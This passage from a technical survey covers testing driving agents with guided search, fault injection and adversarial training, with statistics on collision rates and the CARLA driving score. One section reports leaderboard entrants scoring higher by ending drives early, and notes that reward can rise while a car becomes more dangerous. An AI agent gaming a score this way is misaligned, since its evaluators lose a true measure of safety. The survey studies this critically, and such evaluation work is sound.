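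STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates:

1. Run the agent from random starting states to collect a first set of episodes.
2. Score each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of a failure, and how strongly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next best ones. Low reward, a high probability of failure and weak preferences all make an episode more promising.
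3. Cut two episodes at points where the agent evaluates its situation in nearly the same way, and join the beginning of one to the end of the other.
4. Alter a state in some episodes, for instance by changing the brightness or adding dirt to the camera lens, and run the agent from there.
5. Keep the best episodes and repeat, for up to ten generations.
6. Run the final episodes and discard any that the agent does not reproduce.

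To decide whether two situations match in step 3, STARLA divides the agent's estimated value for each action by a number d and rounds up. With d = 0.5, values of 3.2 and 3.4 both give 7, so they match, while 3.6 gives 8. A larger d makes matches easier to find but less accurate.

In step 6, if the agent chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA replaces the agent's observation with the state from the episode and lets it choose again. The replacement is usually similar to the real state, but it still slightly alters the input, so some of the failures STARLA finds may depend on an imperfect sensor.

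The experiments used agents trained by deep Q-learning on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. With equal numbers of test episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures in the pole task and random testing found 1,789. In the car task, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. When the initial random episodes also counted towards the total, STARLA found 25 per cent more failures than random testing in the pole task and 11 per cent more in the car task.

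These agents failed often, about a third of the time in the first exercise, so random testing could find failures easily. The results do not show how much STARLA would help with an agent that rarely fails. STARLA also needs a fixed list of actions, so it would not work unchanged on a policy that outputs a continuous steering angle.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested Roach, an RL agent trained with PPO to drive in CARLA, by varying the route, the weather and the starting positions of vehicles. It compared random testing with five guided methods, not including STARLA, and gave each method five 12-hour runs. A "crash" was a collision or a failure to arrive within 200 steps. To exclude impossible tests, the study counted a crash only if CaRL, the map-based RL agent, succeeded on the same drive.

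Random testing found an average of 157 crashes in 2,377 tests. The best guided method, MDPFuzz, found 291 in 1,909, but its results varied widely between runs. Two of the other methods found fewer crashes than random testing (140 and 77), possibly in part because they spend computing time deciding what to test.

MDPFuzz's crashes were also less varied than those from random testing. When Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by how the car had moved, MDPFuzz's fell into two groups and random testing's into about six. A developer who wants to find different weaknesses may therefore learn more from a smaller but more varied set of crashes.

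*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) stays closer to random testing. It assumes that failing test cases lie close together, so it prioritizes the regions around known failures while still spreading its tests widely. According to *FairTest* (2026), this takes half as much effort to find a failure as random testing does.

### The probability of harm in service

To estimate how often faults will cause harm on the road, a tester needs two numbers for every fault f in every driving situation:

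rate of harm = Σ (rate at which f occurs) × (probability that f causes harm)

Guided search looks for faults where the second number is high. It provides no information about the first, which has to come from data on real hardware, software and traffic.

Of the faults DriveFI selected, 82 per cent caused a hazard, but the 460 that did were only 0.16 per cent of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios. If all the possible faults were equally likely, the probability that one would cause a hazard would be at least 0.16 per cent, since some of the rejected faults may also be dangerous. They are not equally likely, however, and no one has measured how often an obstacle disappears from Apollo's data compared with how often the throttle command jumps to its maximum.

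Statistical methods can correct for biased selection if every fault had some known chance of being chosen. DriveFI and STAFI select faults by fixed rules, so most had no chance, and no later calculation can estimate how much those faults contribute to the risk.

Roach failed in 7.2 per cent of 1,000 random drives, which gives an estimate of its failure rate under Kang and colleagues' mix of routes, weather and traffic. That mix may not match what a car meets in service. MDPFuzz's rate of 15 per cent reflects how well the method finds crashes, not how often Roach fails. STARLA also produces rules that describe when an agent fails, but its developers acknowledge that these rules are not enough to judge the risk of deploying the agent.

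Random hardware faults occur regardless of traffic, but an attacker can choose the moment, as the timed adversary of Fan and colleagues did in SUMO. The average over random faults would therefore understate the danger of a deliberate attack, and the faults found by a guided search better show what could happen.

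## Failure modes, measures and statistical evidence

Any estimate of harm depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Collisions are the obvious choice, but an injection can also make a car weave, stop in the middle of the road or drive through a red light without hitting anything.

### Kinds of failure

| Failure | What the car does | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable trajectory | Weaves from side to side | Steering reversals per minute; spread of the distance from the lane centre |
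| Sustained veering | Drifts or turns steadily to one side | Time until it leaves the lane |
| Missed braking | Does not slow down for an obstacle | Smallest time to collision; speed at impact |
| False stop | Stops on a clear road | Time spent stationary without a reason; braking of the vehicle behind |
| Ignored signal | Passes a red light or stop sign | Offences per signal reached |
| Delayed action | Does the right thing too late | Delay compared with the golden run |
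| Software crash or hang | Gets no new commands | Share of drives affected; time without a valid command |

These measures depend on the car's behaviour and not on how the agent learned to drive, so they suit both imitation-trained and RL-trained agents.

Videos from the Florence campaign on an imitation-trained agent show different failures that the collision counts do not distinguish. Under HopSkipJump, Piazzesi and colleagues saw the waypoints constantly change direction, and the car often failed to steer enough in curves. Under BIM, the car turned right immediately and left the road in every run. Averaging the waypoints over several time steps might reduce the weaving, but it would not remove a constant pull to the right.

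A car can weave without lowering its success rate. With faults in single weights, the car completed 80 per cent of its drives, the same share as in the fault-free golden runs, although videos showed an unstable path. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes a score for such cases that covers how well the car stays centred in its lane, how much it weaves, and whether it follows the speed limit and avoids collisions.

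To measure a delayed action, the tester compares when the car starts to brake or turn in the injected drive and in its golden run. The two drives soon diverge, so the event should come shortly after the injection.

Software crashes need a separate category because the car's behaviour after one depends on what the simulator does without new commands, which might be to repeat the last command or release the throttle. The tester also has to check which program crashed. The CARLA Leaderboard ends the route if the agent's code produces an error, but after some other errors it can resume and repeat the route. If an injected fault crashed the simulator, the repeated drive could replace the failure in the results.

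### A steering error of one degree

The duration of an error can matter more than its size. A simple model of a car, which treats each pair of wheels as one, shows this. If v is the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ the steering error, a car on a straight road turns at the rate

v · tan δ / L

While the angle is small, its sideways distance from the original path after t seconds is approximately

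y = v² · tan δ · t² / 2L

A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres of margin on each side. At 10 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a constant steering error of 1° turns the car by 0.065 radians (3.7°) per second. The car reaches the edge of the lane in about 1.6 seconds, after travelling 16 metres. At 20 m/s it reaches the edge after the same distance, in half the time.

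If the error lasts only 0.1 seconds, the car moves 3 millimetres sideways and ends up pointing 0.37° away from its path. It then drifts sideways at about 0.065 m/s and would take 13 seconds to use up the margin. An agent that runs ten times a second receives about 130 observations in that time, so it has many chances to correct its course.

The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't react. If a faulty actuator adds the error, the camera still shows the lane correctly and the agent can steer back. An otherwise stable agent that steers back by 2° for each metre off centre would eventually hold the car half a metre to one side, still in its lane. But if an altered image makes the network locate the lane wrongly, the agent may not detect the drift, and 1.6 seconds is the better estimate.

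### Rates, distances and times

In AVFI, Jha and colleagues define four measures for a fault-injection campaign:

- The mission success rate is the percentage of drives in which the agent reaches its goal within a fixed time.
- Traffic violations per kilometre include lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions.
- Accidents per kilometre include only collisions.
- Time to traffic violation is the time between the injection and the violation it causes. A longer time gives the system more opportunity to detect the error and correct it.

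If a car leaves its lane, mounts the kerb and hits a wall, that counts as three violations but one accident. One campaign may therefore record more violations than another without causing more accidents.

Rates per kilometre also depend on how the tester averages them. Suppose nine cars each drive a kilometre without an accident and a tenth crashes after 20 metres. Dividing one accident by the total distance of 9.02 kilometres gives 0.11 accidents per kilometre. The tenth car has a rate of 50 per kilometre, so the average of the ten cars' rates is 5. Dividing by total distance is usually better because it prevents one very short drive from dominating the result.

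An average time to violation covers only the drives that had a violation. If one car crashes after two seconds and 99 others finish safely, the average is two seconds. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the share of all drives that had a violation within, say, two, five and ten seconds.

Time to collision works without an actual accident. It is the time until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their present speeds:

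time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a vehicle moving at 6 m/s, it is 5 seconds. The tester usually records the smallest value in the drive. However, a car that follows 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though it could not stop in time if the other braked hard. Headway time, the gap divided by the car's own speed, accounts for this danger, as does the safety potential in DriveFI.

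### The CARLA driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* combines progress and offences into one number for each route:

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the weight of each. The weights are 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Distance driven off the road doesn't improve the score.

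A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 48. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the same drive scores 42, because that version multiplies penalties of 0.6 and 0.7. A tester therefore can't compare scores from different versions.

The CARLA team replaced the multiplied penalties in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score higher by ending a drive early. Suppose an agent hits ten vehicles spread evenly along its route. Under the version 1.0 penalties, it would score 0.6 for completing the route but 7.2 for stopping after a fifth of it, with two collisions. The new formula gives 12.5 for completing the route and 8.3 for stopping at the same point.

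The team states that early stopping will no longer work, but this is true only if infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route. An agent that drives the first half safely but would hit two vehicles in the second scores 50 by stopping halfway and 42 by finishing.

The score can also be the same for very different failures. A car whose software crashes halfway scores 50 if it has committed no infraction, and so does a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route. A false stop may lower the score only slightly. The Leaderboard ends the route after 180 simulated seconds of inactivity, and a shorter stop may lead only to a penalty for low speed. The Leaderboard's log lists each infraction and the reason a route ended, so a tester can report these alongside the score.

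### Why reward is not a safety measure

Several of the studies described earlier use a fall in an RL-trained agent's reward to show that an attack worked. But the reward usually includes progress as well as safety, so an injection can increase it while making the car more dangerous.

Suppose an agent earns one point per metre and loses 100 for a collision. It covers 400 metres without a collision in each of ten undisturbed one-minute drives, so its average reward is 400. A fault then makes it drive too fast. It covers 500 metres in nine drives and crashes after 250 metres in the tenth. The average reward rises to (9 × 500 + 250 − 100)/10 = 465, although the collision rate has risen from 0 to 10 per cent. The average reward would fall below 400 only if the collision penalty were more than 750 points.

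A lower reward can be misleading, because the car may only have slowed down. Imitation-trained agents have no reward unless the tester defines one, so collisions, lane departures and times are better for comparing them with reinforcement-learning agents.

### Effects on other traffic

A false stop can cause a rear-end collision, though it may look safe because the stopping car hits nothing. Suppose two cars travel at 10 m/s and the car in front brakes for no reason. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but one second later, the gap shrinks by 10 metres, so the cars collide if they started 8 metres apart.

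*SUFI* (Maleki and Sangchoolie, 2021) measured the effects of faults injected into one of ten vehicles on a three-lane road in SUMO, a traffic simulator without camera images. The cars followed hand-written rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, so the results do not describe a trained policy. The study classified each outcome by the hardest braking of any vehicle. Braking of up to 0.78 m/s², the maximum in the fault-free golden run, was negligible, braking of up to 5 m/s² was benign, and harder braking or any collision was severe.

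One fault made the car accept smaller gaps when changing lanes. In every benign or severe case, the vehicle behind it in the next lane braked hardest. A tester who recorded only the faulty car's braking might have rated many of these faults as harmless. When a different fault slowed the car's reactions, the faulty car itself braked hardest in 94.6 per cent of cases.

A fault that made the car more willing to overtake on the right caused no severe braking in a 42-second simulation. The car attempted its lane change only near the end, and Maleki and Sangchoolie note that a longer simulation might have produced severe cases.

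### Red lights that the car never reached

The Florence campaign stopped each drive at the first collision. This prevents one crash from producing further offences, but a car that crashes early also meets fewer traffic lights.

| Injection | Collisions in 120 drives | Lights reached | Lights ignored | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 19 | 417 | 28 | 7% |
| Spatial transformation | 18 | 420 | 26 | 6% |
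| HopSkipJump | 56 | 339 | 162 | 48% |
| NewtonFool | 99 | 227 | 156 | 69% |
| BIM | 120 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

BIM caused no red-light offences because every car crashed before its first light, so ranking the conditions by that count alone would make BIM the safest in the campaign. HopSkipJump caused slightly more red-light offences than NewtonFool, but cars ignored a much larger share of lights under NewtonFool.

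Dividing by the number of lights reached removes only part of the problem, because the cars that got that far were those the attack had affected least or those on easier routes. To measure behaviour at red lights properly, a tester can start each drive shortly before a light and begin the injection there.

The result for spatial transformation may be misleading for another reason. Piazzesi and colleagues allowed the attack to shift the image by up to 80 per cent of its size and rotate it by up to 160°. A camera-based agent could not be expected to drive normally with images altered that much, yet the car did about as well as in the golden runs. The attack probably returned most images with little or no change. Testers should therefore log how much each injection altered the observation, to distinguish attacks that did nothing from attacks the agent withstood.

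### Intervals for the Florence counts

A collision rate from 120 drives is only an estimate. For k collisions in n drives, with p = k/n, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, provided the drives are independent.

| Injection | Collisions | Rate | 95% interval |
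|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 19 of 120 | 16% | 10–23% |
| Spatial transformation | 18 of 120 | 15% | 10–22% |
| HopSkipJump | 56 of 120 | 47% | 38–56% |
| NewtonFool | 99 of 120 | 82.5% | 75–88% |
| BIM | 120 of 120 | 100% | 97–100% |

The interval for HopSkipJump lies well above that of the golden runs, so the additional collisions are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is 31 percentage points, with an interval of about 20 to 42 points.

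The fault injections used only five drives per scenario, so a result of no collisions is compatible with a fault that causes a collision in half of all drives. If the true collision rate is p, the probability of no collisions in five independent drives is (1 − p)⁵. At p = 52 per cent this is 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95 per cent interval.

Combining the four scenarios gives 20 drives for each type of fault:

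| Location of the fault | Range of injected values | Completed | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | ±1,000 | 4 | 16 |
| One neuron | ±10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| One neuron in each layer | ±50 | 5 | 14 |
| One neuron in each layer | ±100 | 0 | 20 |
| One weight | ±1,000 | 16 | 3 |
| One weight | ±10,000 | 16 | 4 |

At ±10,000, there were 20 collisions with faults in neurons and 4 with faults in weights, a difference far too large to be due to chance, even with so few drives. Wan and colleagues found the opposite in their drone experiments, where bit flips in weights did more harm than those in neurons, so the ranking may depend on the fault model or the network.

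Piazzesi and colleagues also report that widening the range for weights made no significant difference, but the data are too sparse to support this. For 3 and 4 collisions in 20 drives, the exact confidence intervals are 3 to 38 per cent and 6 to 44 per cent, so the true rate could have doubled undetected.

### Drives that resemble one another

All of these intervals assume independent drives, but the 120 golden runs were 30 repetitions of each of four scenarios. Three scenarios had two collisions each and the fourth had 13. Another 30 repetitions of the same scenarios would provide little evidence of how the agent drives in other scenarios.

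If each scenario contributes m drives, the effective number of independent drives is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how much more alike two drives in the same scenario are than two from different scenarios. For the golden runs, ρ is about 0.21, so the 120 drives are worth about 17 independent ones. The interval for the collision rate then widens from 10–23 per cent to about 5–39 per cent. This is a rough calculation, because four scenarios are too few to estimate ρ well.

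The effect of HopSkipJump also varied, from one added collision in the easier Town 1 scenario to 11 to 13 in each of the others. An estimate of how much the attack would increase collisions on new routes has only four data points, the differences in each scenario. Their average is still 31 percentage points, but the interval runs from about 1 to 60.

In SUFI, Maleki and Sangchoolie gave the lane-change parameter 100 values at each of 20 injection times, for 2,000 simulations. When the fault lasted one time step, 600 of the outcomes were negligible, 100 benign and 1,297 severe, and three faults had no effect. None of the faults injected in the first three seconds led to a severe outcome. The outcome counts are close to multiples of 100, which suggests that nearly all the values had the same effect at any given injection time. If so, the simulations provide closer to 20 independent observations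 than 2,000.

### Paired seeds

When a tester pairs each injected drive with a golden run that uses the same seed, they can compare the two more precisely by looking only at pairs with different outcomes. If the injection has no effect, the crash in these pairs should occur in the injected drive about as often as in the golden run.

For example, suppose 19 of 120 golden runs end in a collision and 27 of the 120 matching injected runs do. If the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated groups, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 25 per cent. McNemar's test instead uses the pairs whose outcome changed. If nine pairs changed from safe to crash and only one changed the other way, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 2 per cent.

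Fixing the random seed does not necessarily make a drive repeatable. In the harder Town 2 scenario, the 30 golden runs (those without an injection) used a fixed seed and two kinds of weather, and produced 15 successes, 13 collisions and apparently two timeouts. A fully repeatable simulation could have produced at most two outcomes, one for each kind of weather. Testers should therefore do several golden runs with the same seed to see how much the outcome varies without an injection.

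### Retrained agents

An agent retrained with the same method may be more or less sensitive to the same attack, so even thousands of drives with one trained network do not show how the method performs in general.

Suppose the collision rates of retrained agents average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After 1,000 drives with one agent, the standard error for the method's average is about 5.1 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of agent. Splitting the same 1,000 drives equally among ten agents reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points.

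Variation between training runs matters most when comparing the robustness of RL and imitation learning. Such a comparison needs several agents of each kind, with similar networks and sensors. The Florence campaign tested one set of weights, so its results can't support a claim about imitation learning as a whole. The same applies to attackers that learn, such as the adversaries of Fan, Lei and Chang, because their results can also vary widely between training runs.

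### How many drives a rare failure requires

The number of drives needed to detect a difference depends mainly on how large the difference is. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent drives. For a difference as large as that between the golden runs and HopSkipJump, 32 drives per group would be enough. Detecting an increase from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 per group, and an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500.

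A tester can use the "rule of three" to show that a failure is rare. If n independent drives produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 drives without a failure.

An agent that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 drives without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. The tester should decide in advance how many drives to make and what to do if one fails, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

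The same rule applies to distances. To show fewer than one accident per million kilometres, a car has to drive 3 million kilometres without an accident. At an average of 10 m/s this takes about 83,000 hours, or five weeks on 100 simulators running in real time.

### What the simulator leaves out

Running more drives narrows the interval around an estimated rate, but it does not correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too well or pedestrians never step out from behind a parked car, the estimate will be wrong however many drives are run.

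Maleki and Sangchoolie note that the value of their results for real vehicles depends on how accurately SUMO models the driver-assistance functions. SUMO also omits weather, and their tool doesn't represent the underlying hardware. CARLA includes weather and camera images, but Wong and colleagues switched off its lighting effects on their simulated patches.

A tester can check the simulator by repeating a few safe injections with a real car on a closed track. For the steering error of 1°, the tester would compare how quickly the real and simulated cars move sideways. Agreement would support the simulator's model of steering at that speed, but not its camera images or traffic.

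### Safety standards for road vehicles

The British standards body BSI (2023) defines fault injection testing for automated driving as deliberately inserting faults, errors or failures in order to observe how the driving system or the safety driver responds. This definition covers the Florence method of writing wrong values directly into a network.

ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in cars, covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as mistakes in design or programming. It grades the required rigour by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) covers software, from verifying individual units to testing the complete embedded software.

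According to *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, the first edition of ISO 26262 highly recommends fault injection at the system level for ASIL C and D, to test safety measures that do not operate in normal driving. For software, two testing-tool vendors summarize the standard differently. Parasoft lists fault injection as recommended for ASIL A and B and highly recommended for C and D, while Rapita Systems lists it as highly recommended only for D. They may be describing different tables or editions, so a developer working at ASIL C has to check the standard itself.

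Fault injection can test a safety measure, but most of the experiments on trained agents did not use it that way. If a car has a monitor that should brake when the steering computer fails, for example, the tester injects that failure and checks whether the car brakes in time. The Florence agent had no such monitor, so injecting faults could only show how much harm they did.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with AI directly. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI components. A flipped weight bit is a random hardware error, and a bug in the training program is a systematic one. An output insufficiency occurs when a network overlooks a pedestrian even though its hardware and code work correctly.

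The August 2024 draft from ISO has sections on fault models, on testing AI components and on virtual versus physical testing. An annex covers the shortcomings of ISO 26262 for machine learning. The draft has separate sections on supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers, but no section heading on reinforcement learning. The supervised-learning sections are easier to apply to imitation-trained agents, which learn from an expert's answers. The developer of an RL-trained agent would have to work out how requirements for training data apply to a simulator and a reward. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

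## What protective measures change when the injections are repeated

To test a protective measure, a tester repeats a campaign with the measure switched on and changes nothing else. This takes four sets of drives, because the tester needs drives with and without the injection both when the measure is on and when it is off. The drives without an injection show how the measure affects normal driving. For example, the retraining that Wu and colleagues tried against steering attacks made their agent follow its path less accurately when nobody was attacking it.

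Repeating a random bit flip is simple because the flip doesn't depend on the protective measure. But an attacker can compute a new perturbation for the protected agent, so replaying only the old perturbations tests the measure against an attacker who has not adapted to it.

### Adversarial training as a two-player game

In adversarial training, the agent learns to drive while an adversary alters its observations. The two often train in turns, the agent against the current adversary and then the adversary against the improved agent.

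Many versions treat this as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary loses whatever the agent gains. With π for the agent's policy and ν for the adversary's, the aim is

max over π, min over ν of E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]

In a general-sum game, each player has its own reward. Two recent methods from Beijing Jiaotong University take this approach: IGCARL, from *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025), and CARRL, from *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (January 2026). In both, the agent's reward at each step is

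r = v/v_max − c

where v is the car's speed and c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The adversary's reward is c alone.

A car that drives undisturbed for 30 steps at 13 m/s, with v_max at 15 m/s, would earn about 26 points. It would earn about 12 if it crashed halfway and nothing if it never moved. A zero-sum adversary would therefore gain more by keeping the car still than by crashing it, which is why Fan and colleagues also rewarded their timed attacker only for collisions.

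The disadvantage is that the agent gets little practice against attacks that only make it stop, which matters because a false stop can cause a rear-end collision. Neither paper trains a zero-sum version of its own method for comparison, so the case for the general-sum version also rests on this kind of argument rather than on measurement.

### IGCARL

IGCARL's agent makes an unprotected left turn in SUMO. It receives the same traffic measurements as the agents that Fan and colleagues attacked and, like them, controls only acceleration. The adversary, trained with SAC, chooses a target acceleration for the agent. BIM then searches for a perturbation within ε that makes the agent apply it. The adversary has no attack budget, so it can interfere at every step.

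Training under constant attack can spoil normal driving, so the agent has to satisfy two constraints:

E[min(Q₁(o, a), Q₂(o, a))] ≤ 0.01
E[‖π(o) − π(o′)‖²] ≤ 0.01

Q₁ and Q₂ are the adversary's estimates of how likely an action is to lead to a collision. The upper constraint keeps this risk low when the observation o is genuine. The lower one keeps the action for the altered observation o′ close to the action for o. Training penalises the agent for breaking a constraint, and the penalty grows as long as the violation continues.

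The comparison includes three ordinary RL agents (PPO, SAC and TD3) and two methods that aim for safe driving but do not train under attack (SAC_Lag and FNI). DARRL trains under attack, but its adversary plans only one step at a time. The table gives the percentage of 200 test drives that ended in a collision, and the average speed without an attack.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Speed (m/s) |
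|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 13.05 |
| SAC | 0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 | 13.11 |
| TD3 | 22.3 | 34.4 | 45.3 | 76.5 | 13.04 |
| SAC_Lag | 0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 13.12 |
| FNI | 0 | 9.6 | 49.8 | 93.0 | 12.76 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 | 12.78 |
| IGCARL | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 12.57 |

At the two larger limits, IGCARL completed 74.5 and 87.2 per cent of its drives, compared with 57.3 and 68.2 per cent for DARRL. At the smallest limit, SAC, SAC_Lag and DARRL all crashed less often than IGCARL. Without an attack, IGCARL was about 4 per cent slower than the fastest agent.

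The collision rates for IGCARL and DARRL fell when the perturbation limit rose from ε = 0.03 to 0.05. This is suspicious because an attacker with the higher limit can still use every perturbation allowed at the lower one, so the best attack should cause at least as many collisions. Either the adversary failed to find the strongest attack at 0.05, or the researchers trained separate agents for each limit. If the adversary failed to find it, IGCARL's true collision rate at 0.05 is at least 25.5 per cent, not 12.8.

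### CARRL

CARRL trains the agent against an adversary that has to choose its moments. If xₜ is 1 when the adversary attacks at step t and 0 when it does not, the agent observes

s̃ₜ = sₜ + xₜδₜ, with x₀ + x₁ + … + x_{T−1} ≤ N

where δₜ is the perturbation. In the experiments, a drive lasts up to T = 30 steps and the budget N is 5. The driving task is the same left turn in SUMO.

The agent's consistency constraint is

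E[D_KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|s̃ₜ)) | xₜ = 1] ≤ 0.1

The divergence D_KL measures how much the agent's choice of action differs between the true and the altered observation. The average covers only the attacked steps, because the divergence is zero at all the others. If the divergence were 0.5 at five attacked steps, the average over all 30 steps would be 0.08, and the agent would satisfy the constraint despite reacting strongly to every attack.

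A small attack budget also leaves few attacked steps to learn from, at most a sixth of the steps in a full-length drive. CARRL therefore stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws each training batch equally from the two.

The researchers tested every agent in 500 drives per training run. The table again gives collision rates in per cent and the speed without an attack.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed (m/s) |
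|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC | 10.8 | 56.7 | 87.0 | 90.8 | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 12.7 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 12.76 |
| SAC_Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| FNI | 0 | 56.3 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

CARRL completed 95.6 per cent of its drives at ε = 0.05, about twice as many as SAC_Lag, the next best. At ε = 0.07, it completed only 61.3 per cent.

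With no attack, CARRL also drove 15 per cent more slowly than PPO. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so CARRL needs about 28 per cent less distance to stop. Some of its advantage may come from its lower speed. SAC_Lag slowed to 11.4 m/s under the strongest attack and still crashed in 61 per cent of drives, so low speed is probably not the whole explanation. A tester could check by limiting PPO to 11 m/s and repeating the attacks.

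When the adversary could attack at every step, CARRL had a 26.8 per cent lower collision rate than a version trained against constant attacks, but its success rate was 6.5 per cent lower. More of its drives must therefore have ended with the car neither crashing nor reaching its lane.

The two studies cannot show whether CARRL or IGCARL is better, because the CARRL study did not include IGCARL as a baseline and the IGCARL study used an adversary without a budget. Results also differ for the baselines they share. Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5 per cent of drives in one study and 18.3 per cent in the other, although both used a left turn with the same traffic density.

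### How far the attackers adapted

Both studies compute each perturbation from the gradients of the agent under test, so this part of the attack adapts to the protected agent. The adversary's network picks the target acceleration and, in CARRL, when to attack. Neither paper states whether the researchers trained a new adversary network against each finished agent.

If the tests reused the adversary from training, only the protected agent had already trained against it. A stricter test would train several new adversaries against each finished agent and report the results for the most damaging one. Until someone does this, the collision rates for IGCARL and CARRL are best read as lower estimates of what a determined attacker could cause.

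Adversarial training could also work for an agent trained by imitation. The expert would supply the right action for each altered observation, and the consistency constraints need no reward.

### Limiting the values inside the network

Adversarial training prepares the agent for altered observations, but it sets no limit on what a hardware fault can write into a neuron. Ranger, from Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, adds such limits to a finished network:

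1. Run the network on a fifth of its training data and record the largest and smallest output of each activation layer.
2. Insert an operation after each of these layers that moves any value outside the recorded range to the nearest end of it.
3. Apply the same limits to operations that follow directly, such as pooling.

If a layer's outputs normally stay below 10, an output that should be 0.9 but is 900 is reduced to 10. The value is still wrong, but later layers are more likely to mask the error.

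Step 3 matters because a fault can also occur between two activation layers. Suppose the first layer has a limit of 10 and the next a limit of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling between them changes a 2 to 1,026. Without a limit on the pooling, the next layer reduces this value only to its own limit of 1,000 and passes it on.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman repeated their bit flips with these limits in place on the two steering networks, neither trained by RL. They counted steering deviations above thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees as errors. The share of flips that caused such errors fell from 25.0 to 0.5 per cent in Comma.ai's network and from 20.4 to 7.4 per cent in NVIDIA's Dave. The researchers attribute the smaller reduction in Dave to its last step, an arctangent function that turns small errors into large changes of angle.

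The limits increased computation by about 0.5 per cent and did not reduce accuracy. However, the tests used only ten images per network and left out faults in the last layer. They showed fewer wrong steering angles with the limits, but could not show whether there would be fewer crashes, because the networks' output did not steer a car.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also describes setting out-of-range values to zero instead of cutting them to the limit. If the limit is 10, zero is a better replacement than 10 for a neuron that should hold 0.9, but a much worse one for a neuron that should hold 9.5.

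*FRL-FI* applies a similar check to stored weights. It records the range of each layer's weights, widens it by 10 per cent, and skips any operation that uses a weight outside the widened range. On navigation drones, the check added less than 2.7 per cent to the running time. Wan and colleagues combined a range check with a change to how much the agent explores during training. They report up to twice the success rate and 39 per cent better flight quality for their RL-trained agents.

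Range checks miss errors that stay within the expected range. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, the check catches a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not one that turns it into −0.5. An attacker can exploit this. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Ranger's limits did not reduce the success of deliberate bit flips against six image classifiers.

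### Checksums, memory protection and redundant copies

A checksum can detect errors that stay within the normal range. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and a developer can add a row to the table that holds the sum of each column. The extra output should then equal the sum of the other outputs. If the outputs are 2, 5 and −1, the extra one is 6. If a fault turns the 5 into 4, the outputs add up to 5 instead of 6, and the check fails. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so the check has to ignore very small errors.

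Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each number, which usually let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. It doesn't protect calculations, so Chen, Li and Pattabiraman assumed the memory was protected this way and injected their faults elsewhere.

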